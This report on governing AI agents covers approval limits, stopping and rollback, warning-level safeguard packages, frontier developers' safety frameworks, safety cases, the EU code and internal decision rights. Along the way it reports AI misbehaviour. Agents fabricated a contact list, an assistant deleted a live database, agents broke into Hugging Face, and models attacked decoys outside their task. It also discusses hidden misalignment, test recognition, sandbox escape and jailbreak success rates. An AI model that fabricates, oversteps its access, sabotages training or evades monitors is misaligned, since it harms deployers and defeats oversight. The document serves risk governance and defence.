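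Suppose an agent makes 300 requests a day, of which six are irreversible. Reviewing all 300 at two minutes each would take ten hours, more than one person's working day. Reviewing only the six irreversible ones would take 12 minutes, so the company could afford a reviewer who understands what they are approving.

Requiring approval also slows work down. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user who must approve every action can't start a large task and walk away. Some users respond by switching off permission checks, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions now start with them off. An approval rule that staff find intolerable may therefore protect the company less than a narrower rule they would follow.

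Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing or pausing the agents when requests exceed it. They also recommend planting known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch. Without this test, a company could easily mistake a 97% approval rate for evidence that its agents are well behaved.

### Stopping and rolling back

Stopping an agent limits further harm, and rolling back restores the system to an earlier state, but both depend on someone noticing the problem first. In Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026), Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI treats a kill switch as the last line of defence. She considers it a bigger challenge to design agents so that a wrong decision does limited damage.

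A command to stop one agent can miss others it has started, so Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass down to every agent in the chain. As a backup, each agent should switch itself off after a set time, and the platform should cap how many agents can run at once. The cap limits how much harm any agents the shutdown missed can do before someone finds them.

Rollback requires a saved copy that the agent cannot alter, and it works only for what the organisation controls. Restoring a database will not recall an email, make a leaked password secret again or reverse a payment that a supplier has already spent, so human approval is most useful for actions that nobody can roll back.

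Restoring an old copy also erases legitimate work. If a shop takes 200 orders an hour and saves a copy every hour, a rollback could delete up to 200 genuine orders. Saving copies more often reduces the loss but costs more in storage. Keeping a separate record of orders lets staff re-enter the deleted ones. A manager who doesn't know what a rollback will delete may hesitate to order one, so staff should work that out during a drill.

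### A list of options or a required minimum

Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute published their framework in August 2026, in a report funded by an Australian government department. They distinguish three settings according to who governs the agents. One organisation may run them all, several organisations may agree on shared rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. An agent's owner has fewer controls in each successive setting. A company can shut down its own purchasing agent, for example, but not another company's sales agent that it is negotiating with.

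Companies can misjudge which setting they are in. If a customer uses an AI agent to talk to a company's customer-service agent, the company is dealing with an agent it does not govern, perhaps without knowing it.

Reid and colleagues list controls for each way the agents can fail, either to prevent the failure or to help people recover from it. They often include tests of whether the controls work. One such failure occurred in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on models from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with a matching name, which the rest took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A label showing who had created the file, and on what evidence, would have helped. One recommended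 control for this type of failure is to use models from different companies, but the Village already did so and the error still spread.

The framework leaves the choice of controls to the deployer. Reid and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the likelihood and severity of harm and on the cost of each control, so the same failure can justify very different controls in two organisations. A fixed list would make a company build an approval queue even for an agent that can only read price lists. It could also entrench a bad safeguard. For example, a rule written in 2025 that a person must approve every command would have required a safeguard that caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

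The opposite danger is that a company free to choose will pick the cheapest safeguards, especially if outsiders would bear most of the harm. A small firm may also lack the staff to assess dozens of controls, and an auditor can't easily fault a company for skipping an optional one. Some minimum requirements already exist. Reid and colleagues note that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logging the whole chain of actions.

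Using a unique set of controls for every AI application is unsustainable, according to research reported in MIT Sloan's *4 areas where companies need AI guardrails* and based on interviews with 48 leaders at 28 organisations. One emerging alternative is a shared platform that logs what agents do, limits their access and refers some decisions to people. A team that launches an agent on such a platform gets the basic safeguards without having to choose them.

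It seems right to require a few inexpensive safeguards that the others depend on, namely a separate identity for each agent, minimal permissions, a protected log and a tested way to stop the agent. Any other rule should specify a result, such as the share of planted harmful actions that the safeguards must catch. The company could then replace human approval with an automated check, or the reverse, if it showed that the replacement worked better.

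### What ordinary companies restrict

Most companies have so far limited the risk by giving agents little to do. Business Standard reports that companies are restricting what agents can do, which systems they can access and when people must intervene. It cites a survey of 500 large organisations by the IT company Infosys and the research firm HfS:

| Finding | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Their most advanced agents perform simple, rules-based tasks | Almost 60% |
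| They have deployed agents across the whole enterprise | 16% |
| Their cybersecurity could readily handle threats specific to agents | 16% |
| They are comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data | 12% |

Infosys sells services to companies that want to do more with AI, so it has some interest in portraying those companies as held back. But Reid and colleagues found much the same in their own consultations with marketplaces, insurers, banks and start-ups. Agents for internal use mostly produce work that a person can review or a program can test, such as code. Agents that deal with customers have much narrower jobs, such as extracting information from documents or answering questions from a handbook, and some must refuse to answer if they can't find a source.

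These accounts describe company policy, and the Claude Code figures suggest that practice can be looser. An organisation may truthfully report that its agents need approval for risky commands while many of its programmers have turned approvals off. Checking the settings on employees' machines would be more informative than asking their managers.

### Pairing warning levels with safeguards

The table below is original to this report. IST and Apollo Research have not endorsed it, and nobody has tested it. It uses IST's levels because they are easy to communicate, and it is meant for organisations that have already written rules to settle the ambiguities in those levels. Each package of safeguards includes everything in the rows above it.

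| Level | Safeguards added at this level |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | A named owner; a separate account with only the permissions the task needs; a log the agent cannot edit; a tested way to stop it |
| 1, low | A trial on copied data before live use; regular checks of a sample of the log; expiry dates on permissions |
| 2, medium | An automated check before each action that changes something; human approval of irreversible actions; backups the agent cannot reach; time limits on every agent |
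| 3, high | Access only to listed systems and websites; changes prepared on a copy before release; a second monitor with different evidence; a workload limit for reviewers; planted errors and regular stop drills |
| 4, severe | No live changes unless someone on duty can stop and undo them in time; two people to approve anything irreversible; a clean copy ready to replace each system the agent can alter |
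| 5, emergency | Agents stopped and their credentials revoked; essential work done by hand; restart only from a trusted copy after a new assessment |

The field's level sets the minimum safeguards for every organisation, since a company with no incidents of its own may be using a model that has misbehaved elsewhere. Meeting that minimum takes less work when an agent can do less, so removing a permission is often the easiest way to comply. For example, if the field is at level 3, an agent that can only read price lists has no irreversible actions for anyone to approve and no changes to prepare on a copy. Its owner mainly needs a restricted account, a list of permitted websites, a log and a stop drill.

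The local assessment can raise the package but not lower it. One reasonable rule is to go up a level if the context is high-stakes in Apollo's sense. Under that rule, an AI developer's coding agents would need the level 4 package when the field is at level 3. If an incident inside the organisation is at a higher level than the current package, the organisation should adopt the package for the incident's level. If the package is still too weak by the risk-reduction arithmetic, the organisation should add whichever safeguard provides the missing reduction, even if it belongs to a higher level.

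Deciding which agents to stop at level 5 takes some judgement. An emergency confined to one supplier's model is a reason to stop the agents that use that model and any agents connected to them, but not necessarily every agent in every company. Automatic circuit-breakers for such emergencies belong in the incident plan.

A company may relax a package of safeguards when the reason for it has gone. If a local fact, such as permission to edit live records, raised the level, the company can return to the floor once it has removed the permission and confirmed that the agent can no longer use it. If the field's level falls, the company should wait longer. Some incidents in 2026 took up to four months to come to light or be confirmed, so three quiet months would be weak evidence of improvement. Six months is a more cautious minimum, and the count should restart with each new model version.

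The company can also replace a safeguard that has become unreasonably burdensome if a test shows that the replacement catches at least as many planted harmful actions. It should change one safeguard at a time so it can tell which change caused any new problem. It should keep the log and the means of stopping the agent at every level, because without them it could not find out that it had relaxed the safeguards too much, or do anything about it.

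## How AI developers tie safeguards to thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that links findings about a model to what the company will do. Most of their thresholds concern what a model can do, whereas IST's warning levels depend on what AI systems have already done. A developer can test for an ability before anyone uses the model, so it can add safeguards before the first incident. But a capability threshold doesn't show how likely the harm is, and in 2026 two of the companies found it hard to tell whether their models had crossed one.

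### Three frameworks compared

The main documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026). OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. In August it was preparing a new version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

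| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | Four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, one for automated research | A High or Critical grade in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Capability levels at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards |
| What the company must then do | Carry out its own plan for that threshold and publish its assessment of the risk | Put safeguards in place before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | Apply a mitigation plan prepared in advance |
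| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
| Where loss of control belongs | Mostly under misaligned AI, partly under automated research | A category of its own in the governance framework, but not in the *Preparedness Framework* | A combined category for misalignment and machine-learning research |

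The rules on exceptions mostly concern competition. Anthropic lists what it plans to do at each threshold and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to follow the industry recommendations only if its competitors' position meets certain conditions, so it often needs no exception to go ahead without following them. The main check applies when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much the same danger anyway, so the marginal risk is small. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must then approve the risk assessment themselves.

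OpenAI can relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this could allow OpenAI to release even a model with "critical risk". The company would have to acknowledge the change publicly and still protect its model better than the rival does. The second condition limits the damage from any one exception, but if several companies followed the same rule, each could end up only slightly stricter than the most careless of them.

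Google DeepMind's 2025 framework named internal councils to approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. The company involves outsiders "where required or appropriate", according to its web page *The Frontier Safety Framework*. A newsletter's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the April update an improvement overall. But it calls the new governance section thin and criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

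The companies also classify loss of control differently. Anthropic's misalignment threshold comes closest to covering it. The threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A system crosses it if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the problem to appear first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

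This threshold depends partly on access, so the same model could be above it in one setting and below it in another. Access is also why Google DeepMind's decision to combine misalignment with machine-learning research makes some sense, since a model that does research at its developer has the best opportunity to interfere with training. The combined category is less suitable for an agent that is poor at research but controls a power station.

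OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers loss-of-control risk indirectly, through cybersecurity and self-improvement. Cyber ability is a reasonable stand-in for the ability to escape, since a model that can break into well-protected systems may also be able to break out of its sandbox. But it is a poor guide to everyday accidents. The coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025 needed no hacking skill, because it already had permission to change the data.

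### How OpenAI handled Astra

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, is the clearest recent example of a threshold leading to new safeguards. A model reaches the Critical cyber level if it meets either of two tests that OpenAI set out in August 2026. The first is finding previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and developing working exploits for them without human help. The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

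OpenAI's early tests did not settle whether Astra had reached this level, and in August the company said it could not rule it out. Without waiting for a definite answer, it had paused some of its frontier training by 18 August, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) described work to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the threshold.

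The grade did not prevent a release. Fortune notes that OpenAI had once promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. The two rules are not strictly comparable, because the older grade took safeguards into account and the newer one describes the model's ability before they are added. In OpenAI's framework, "Critical" means that a model needs the strongest safeguards, though people who hear the word might assume that the model will not be released.

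For Astra, those safeguards include limits on who can use its cyber features. They go first to a small group of testers and later to more users through OpenAI's programme for defensive security work, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. The same article gives two of OpenAI's test results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
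| Refused prohibited cyber requests from people trying to get round its rules | 59% | 91.5% |
| Went after decoy systems outside its task when the task was difficult | 56% of comparable tests, without production safeguards | Stayed within its task |

The first result, on misuse, is that Astra let through 8.5% of the prohibited requests, about a fifth as many as its predecessor. But attackers can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one through. That's one reason to restrict the cyber features to known users as well as train the model to refuse.

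The second result is more relevant to loss of control, because nobody asked the models to attack the decoys. It is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test on its own model, and Astra may have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. Restricting the cyber features for customers does little to reduce loss-of-control risk, since an agent inside OpenAI doesn't have to go through the public product. Isolation and monitoring during training are more useful against that risk.

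The safeguards can also disrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they may mistake harmless activity for cyber misuse or unauthorised behaviour, including in long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex, the user may be able to review the flagged action. If a company's own software connects directly to the model, the task stops. A deployer that runs its purchasing agent on Astra should therefore find out in advance what happens to a half-finished order and who will complete it.

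### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

Anthropic rated the misalignment risk of Claude Opus 5 "very low" and that of its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, "low". The *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not use these ratings as thresholds or attach safeguards to them, so the increase does not oblige Anthropic to restrict anything. At the misalignment threshold itself, the company's own plan is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months describing its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk.

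Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how the company reaches such ratings, although it concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and a second model that it calls Model 2. The argument consists of eight claims. The most important ones, in simplified form, are:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably could not do much harm without being noticed.
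- Known misalignment is likely to cause little harm.
- It is very unlikely that the models have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that nobody has found.
- Misalignment that appears only in certain situations is also likely to cause little harm, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.
- If the models did have hidden misalignment of the pervasive kind, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

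The last claim is noticeably weaker than the others, so Anthropic relies mainly on its belief that pervasive hidden misalignment is absent, and less on its ability to contain it. It supports that belief with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an examination of how it trained these models, and an alignment assessment. Two of the four supporting claims reach only "somewhat unlikely", so the "very unlikely" conclusion depends on combining the claims.

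Combining arguments that a model is safe works best if they are independent, as with safeguards. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That one error could weaken both the alignment assessment and the tests of covert capabilities, which would be a common-cause failure. Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. This may help find mistakes, but a misaligned model would be an unreliable reviewer of the case for its own safety.

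A deployer can still use the ratings if it decides for itself what they should trigger. A change from "very low" to "low" could prompt it to repeat the local assessment and check that the stop command still works. The deployer can't calculate from that change how much stronger the safeguards should be, because the ratings aren't tied to frequencies.

### A threshold that is hard to measure

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a number but has still not been easy to apply. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, automated research may plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

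Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year. This is much harder to achieve than doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

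Anthropic has revised the definition more than once and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Since July, the threshold has not counted as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. This could happen if AI sped up research while computing power, for instance, became harder to obtain.

An outside review in the autumn, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's accompanying study estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold of 2 is well inside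 that range, so the estimate could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it.

Few people can check the work, because Anthropic removed much of the analysis before publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's findings harder to verify. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

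Five days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The filing, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, bases this decision on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it has seen from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

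Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. The policy defines such a model as one that crosses the threshold for automated research, so it is unclear whether the requirement applies if the company as a whole has crossed the threshold but no single model has. Any organisation that writes its own thresholds should specify whether they apply to one system or to everything it runs.

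Both companies have nevertheless dealt sensibly with doubtful cases. OpenAI began strengthening its safeguards when it could not rule out the Critical level. In February 2026, Anthropic said that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed an earlier version of its research threshold, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. A deployer could adopt the same rule and, when it cannot tell whether a threshold has been crossed, assume that it has until better evidence arrives.

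### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic's commitments did not depend on its competitors. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The original 2023 policy included a promise to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this approach with version 3.0, a complete rewrite.

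Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one careful company stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It also found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, and now prefers to require a strong argument that the risk is under control.

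Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay, which applies in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

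Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when Anthropic would be under the most pressure to go ahead and when an unconditional pledge would have made the most difference. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but it does not commit to one.

An obvious objection to Anthropic's argument is that every developer could make it. If each company continues because the others would, none will stop, even if all of them would prefer to. A company that says publicly what it will refuse to do at least gives rivals and governments something to follow. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, so Anthropic's promises can affect much more than its own conduct. Thezvi writes about the acceleration at Anthropic that "the labs could choose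 to stop", and rejects the idea that the outcome is beyond their control.

Anthropic's chief executive makes part of the same point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong" (Amodei, 2026). "Or required" refers to having third parties judge the safety arguments of all leading developers, which Anthropic also supports in its policy.

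The new version has some merit, because a pledge that a company would abandon under pressure gives false reassurance. Anthropic now separates what it expects to do from what it hopes the industry will do. It also publishes safety goals and reports whether it has met them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed one goal nearly three months early, in October 2026, by building an automated system to find ways round its safeguards. That goal concerned biological and chemical weapons, though, so meeting it is little evidence of progress on loss of control.

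On balance, the critics are right about the most dangerous case, and, as Anthropic argues, one company cannot solve it alone. A deployer should therefore not assume that a supplier will hold back a model whose safeguards are not ready, and its own plans should include the option of not using that model.

### Making the developer prove its case

Another approach, which OpenAI proposed in September 2026, is to require a safety case before frontier training continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, where operators have to justify their systems before using them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers be able to explain why their systems are safe enough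 to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training as part of development.

Requiring a safety case changes what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. With an ordinary threshold, training continues unless a test shows that the model has crossed it. If the developer needs a safety case, training stops unless someone can show that it is safe to continue. For example, a model might mention so often that it is being tested that nobody can interpret its results. That finding would not trigger an ordinary threshold, but it would take away some of the evidence the developer needs for a safety case.

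Applying the requirement to training makes sense because agents can do harm before release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. It is also harder than writing a safety case for a finished product, because the model changes while the developer is arguing about it. A workable case would have to cover a limited period. For example, a developer might claim that a training run can safely continue for another two weeks, and support this with three further claims:

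- The agents cannot reach any outside system. The evidence would be attempts by security staff to get out of the same environment.
- Monitoring would catch an agent that tried. The evidence would be the share of planted attempts that it caught.
- Staff could stop the whole run within five minutes. The evidence would be a recent drill.

If the drill took 20 minutes, the third claim would be false, and the developer would have to fix the problem or show that the delay was harmless. After two weeks the developer would need new evidence, because a more capable model might escape an environment that had contained the earlier one.

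The main weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the project to continue. They can choose favourable evidence, and a long, well-organised argument can look convincing even if one of its assumptions is wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as a good assessment. The strictness of a safety-case requirement therefore depends on the person who can reject the case. That person should be independent of the training team and have time to look for scenarios the case omits, as well as check that its claims have evidence.

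### Acceptable risk under the EU code

The European Union's code of practice combines these ideas in one procedure. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out its safety and security part in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The code is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act, and the safety and security part applies only to providers of the most advanced models, according to the drafters' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

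Loss of control is one of four categories of risk that the code requires a provider to always assess, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same four categories and includes a step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The code may therefore explain why loss of control is a separate category in this framework but not in the company's older document.

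The provider must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. It must then identify the risks, analyse how likely and severe they are, and compare them with the limits it has set. If a risk is too high, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, repeating the process until every risk is acceptable. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the provider must record its rules in a Framework and use a Model Report to show how it applied them to each model.

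The limits are usually tiers based on a model's capabilities, and the tiers can also account for its tendencies. The provider has to leave a safety margin, so a model just below the limit might still need more protection. For example, a limit of 2 on METR's estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress, with a margin that covered the uncertainty, would have triggered a response long before the best estimate reached 2.

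The AI Act requires the measures in the code to be proportionate to the risks, taking account of their severity and probability. In practice, a provider should examine a more dangerous model more closely and document it in more detail. This is hard to apply to loss of control because nobody knows how probable it is. Samwald and colleagues partly address this by also recognising the precautionary principle for risks that nobody can fully assess from the available data. A provider therefore cannot treat a lack of data as proof that a light assessment is enough.

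The code is stricter than Anthropic's policy in one respect, because the cycle ends when the risk is acceptable, whether or not a rival's model is just as dangerous. But the provider proposes its own limit, so it has the same reason to be lenient as any company that chooses its own tolerable frequency. Writing the limit down beforehand at least makes it awkward to raise after a model exceeds it. A deployer can do the same for its purchasing agent by recording the largest acceptable loss before the trial begins, when nobody yet has an interest in excusing the result.

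## Who decides inside the organisation

Writing down the largest acceptable loss before a trial helps only if somebody has the power to enforce the limit. Before the first alarm, an organisation has to decide who can rate the risk, who can stop a system, who can restart it, and who can overrule those decisions.

One named person should own the rating, with a named deputy, and neither should depend on the system's launch for a bonus or promotion. A team is a less dependable owner because companies reorganise. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Staff with a worrying finding need to know whom to call, even after a reorganisation. The owner should be able to raise the rating alone but need a second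 signature to lower it, because a rating that is too low does more harm than one that is briefly too high.

Whoever is on duty should be able to stop an agent without asking for approval. Suppose that pausing a coding agent for an hour wastes $2,000 of work, and that letting it run would cost $200,000 if the alert is genuine. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance that the alert is genuine is above 1% (2,000 ÷ 200,000), so a manager who wants to be fairly sure before acting sets the threshold far too high. This assumes that the pause itself does little damage, so engineers should design one that freezes the agent's work safely.

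OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind in August. It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggested a breach of a critical security boundary, its safety, security and research teams had 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Under this rule, nobody has to persuade the others that the alert is real before the agent is stopped.

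The rule still allows an agent to run for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. In November OpenAI announced that it could halt a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). If the August time limits still apply, stopping the model accounts for only about 1% of the longest delay, and detection and human judgement account for the rest. OpenAI has removed the human decision in one clear-cut case, so work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

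Restarting an agent should require approval from more people than stopping it, because the agent does no further harm while it is off and there is time to find out what happened. The team that wants the agent restarted should supply information but not make the decision. The organisation should also specify that the agent stays off if nobody decides, because a delay could otherwise be treated as approval.

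Somebody has to be able to settle disagreements, and in most companies that is the chief executive. This power is safest if it covers ratings and restarts but never a pause already under way, and if the chief executive records a reason, which the board will read, each time they use it.

### A protocol for one alert

Suppose a monitoring tool reports at 2 a.m. that an internal coding agent has used an engineer's password to open the tool's own settings. The protocol below is an invented example for a mid-sized developer.

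| Role | Task | May decide alone | Needs someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on duty | Pause the agent and everything it started within 5 minutes; save the log | To pause | To restart |
| Security | Revoke the agent's credentials and check what it reached, within 30 minutes | To pause other agents | To declare a false alarm (safety team) |
| Safety team | Find out why it happened and rate the risk again by the end of the next working day | To raise the rating | To lower the rating (security) |
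| Legal | Preserve evidence and list who has to be told, the same day | To send notices the law requires | To make voluntary disclosures (chief executive) |
| Chief executive | Decide on a restart if the alert was genuine or the teams disagree | To keep the agent off | To restart against the safety team's advice (24 hours' written notice to the board) |
| Board | Review genuine incidents and every override | To keep the agent off | To restart (chief executive) |

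Only the engineer and security have to act at night. If the engineer doesn't respond within five minutes, the system should pause the agent automatically. Everyone else can wait until morning because the agent will already be paused.

If the engineer had been testing the monitoring tool, security and the safety team could agree that it was a false alarm and restart the agent. If the agent had taken the password on its own, the chief executive would decide whether to restart it, with the new rating and the lawyers' list at hand. Legal cannot delay the pause, however awkward the resulting record is.

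The 24 hours' notice gives the board a chance to intervene before a disputed restart. It also makes overruling the safety team slightly harder, because the chief executive has to write down an argument that directors may later compare with the outcome.

### How two developers divide the powers

Anthropic's procedure is mostly about approving models. Its specialists draft a Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or deploy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision and the internal criticism afterwards, except in cases that rest heavily on marginal risk.

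Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions, interprets the policy, reviews major contracts, oversees resources for safety and receives complaints that the company has broken its own rules. Giving one person all these tasks means staff know whom to ask, but the officer might have to judge a complaint about a decision they approved. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff take complaints to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer, and to a board member if the complaint is about the officer's conduct. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer. The procedure has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

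At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews whether safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend approving a deployment, testing further or strengthening the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A board committee can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. That power applies to releases, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test.

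Both companies have therefore been clearer about who approves a model than about who stops an agent at night. Carlucci and colleagues likewise found nobody named to pause a model already in use. OpenAI's August rule partly fills this gap by making three teams responsible, but it leaves open which person has to act.

### Checking the powers through internal audit

A protocol can look sound and still fail because nobody follows it. Most large companies have an internal audit function to catch this. Its auditors check the company's controls independently of the managers who run them and report directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, adapt the idea to AI developers and distinguish three levels of audit:

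| Level | What auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether safety tests and classifiers reflect how the model really behaves | Fast | High |
| System | Whether monitoring, access controls and incident response work in practice | Moderately fast | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the right people decide, escalate and override, with the right information | Slowly | Low |

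Decision rights belong to the governance level, which is the cheapest to audit because auditors mainly interview people and read documents. But such an audit can be misleading. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies when hackers breached it in 2017 through known, unpatched flaws. Auditors of the protocol above should therefore also sample real alerts and compare their logged times with the five-minute limit. They should ask night-shift engineers whether they would pause an agent without calling anyone, and check that the board received a written reason for every override.

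To check whether a control works, auditors need incident records and interviews as well as policies. Gomez and colleagues argue that without the records and interviews, an audit can confirm only that the control is well designed. Access to the model's weights or training methods would be riskier because a leak could be catastrophic, so they suggest measures such as secure rooms and time-limited access. If auditors can't get access even under those conditions, they should say that they can offer only limited assurance.

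Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent Chief Audit Executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. Employees know how the company really works and can see sensitive material safely, while outsiders make it harder to accuse the company of judging its own work. Insiders who helped design a control should not audit it until some time has passed. The arrangement can change as a company grows. The British bank Monzo first outsourced its internal audit, then shared the work with outsiders, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

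Organisations usually audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three releases. They suggest annual audits for governance, more frequent ones where risks change quickly, and rapid six-to-eight-week reviews after an incident. Automated checks could run continuously, for instance to flag any agent that restarted without two approvals.

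Gomez and colleagues did not test this design at a developer. When they wrote, they found little evidence that outside checks on developers extended to governance. Anthropic now promises to commission a review about once a year of whether it has followed its main procedures. This resembles a governance audit but doesn't cover whether the resulting decisions were good.

### What the law expects of directors

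Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law gives directors a duty to oversee the company, established in the 1996 *Caremark* case. A legal commentary on Mondaq explains that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system for bringing important risks to the board's attention.

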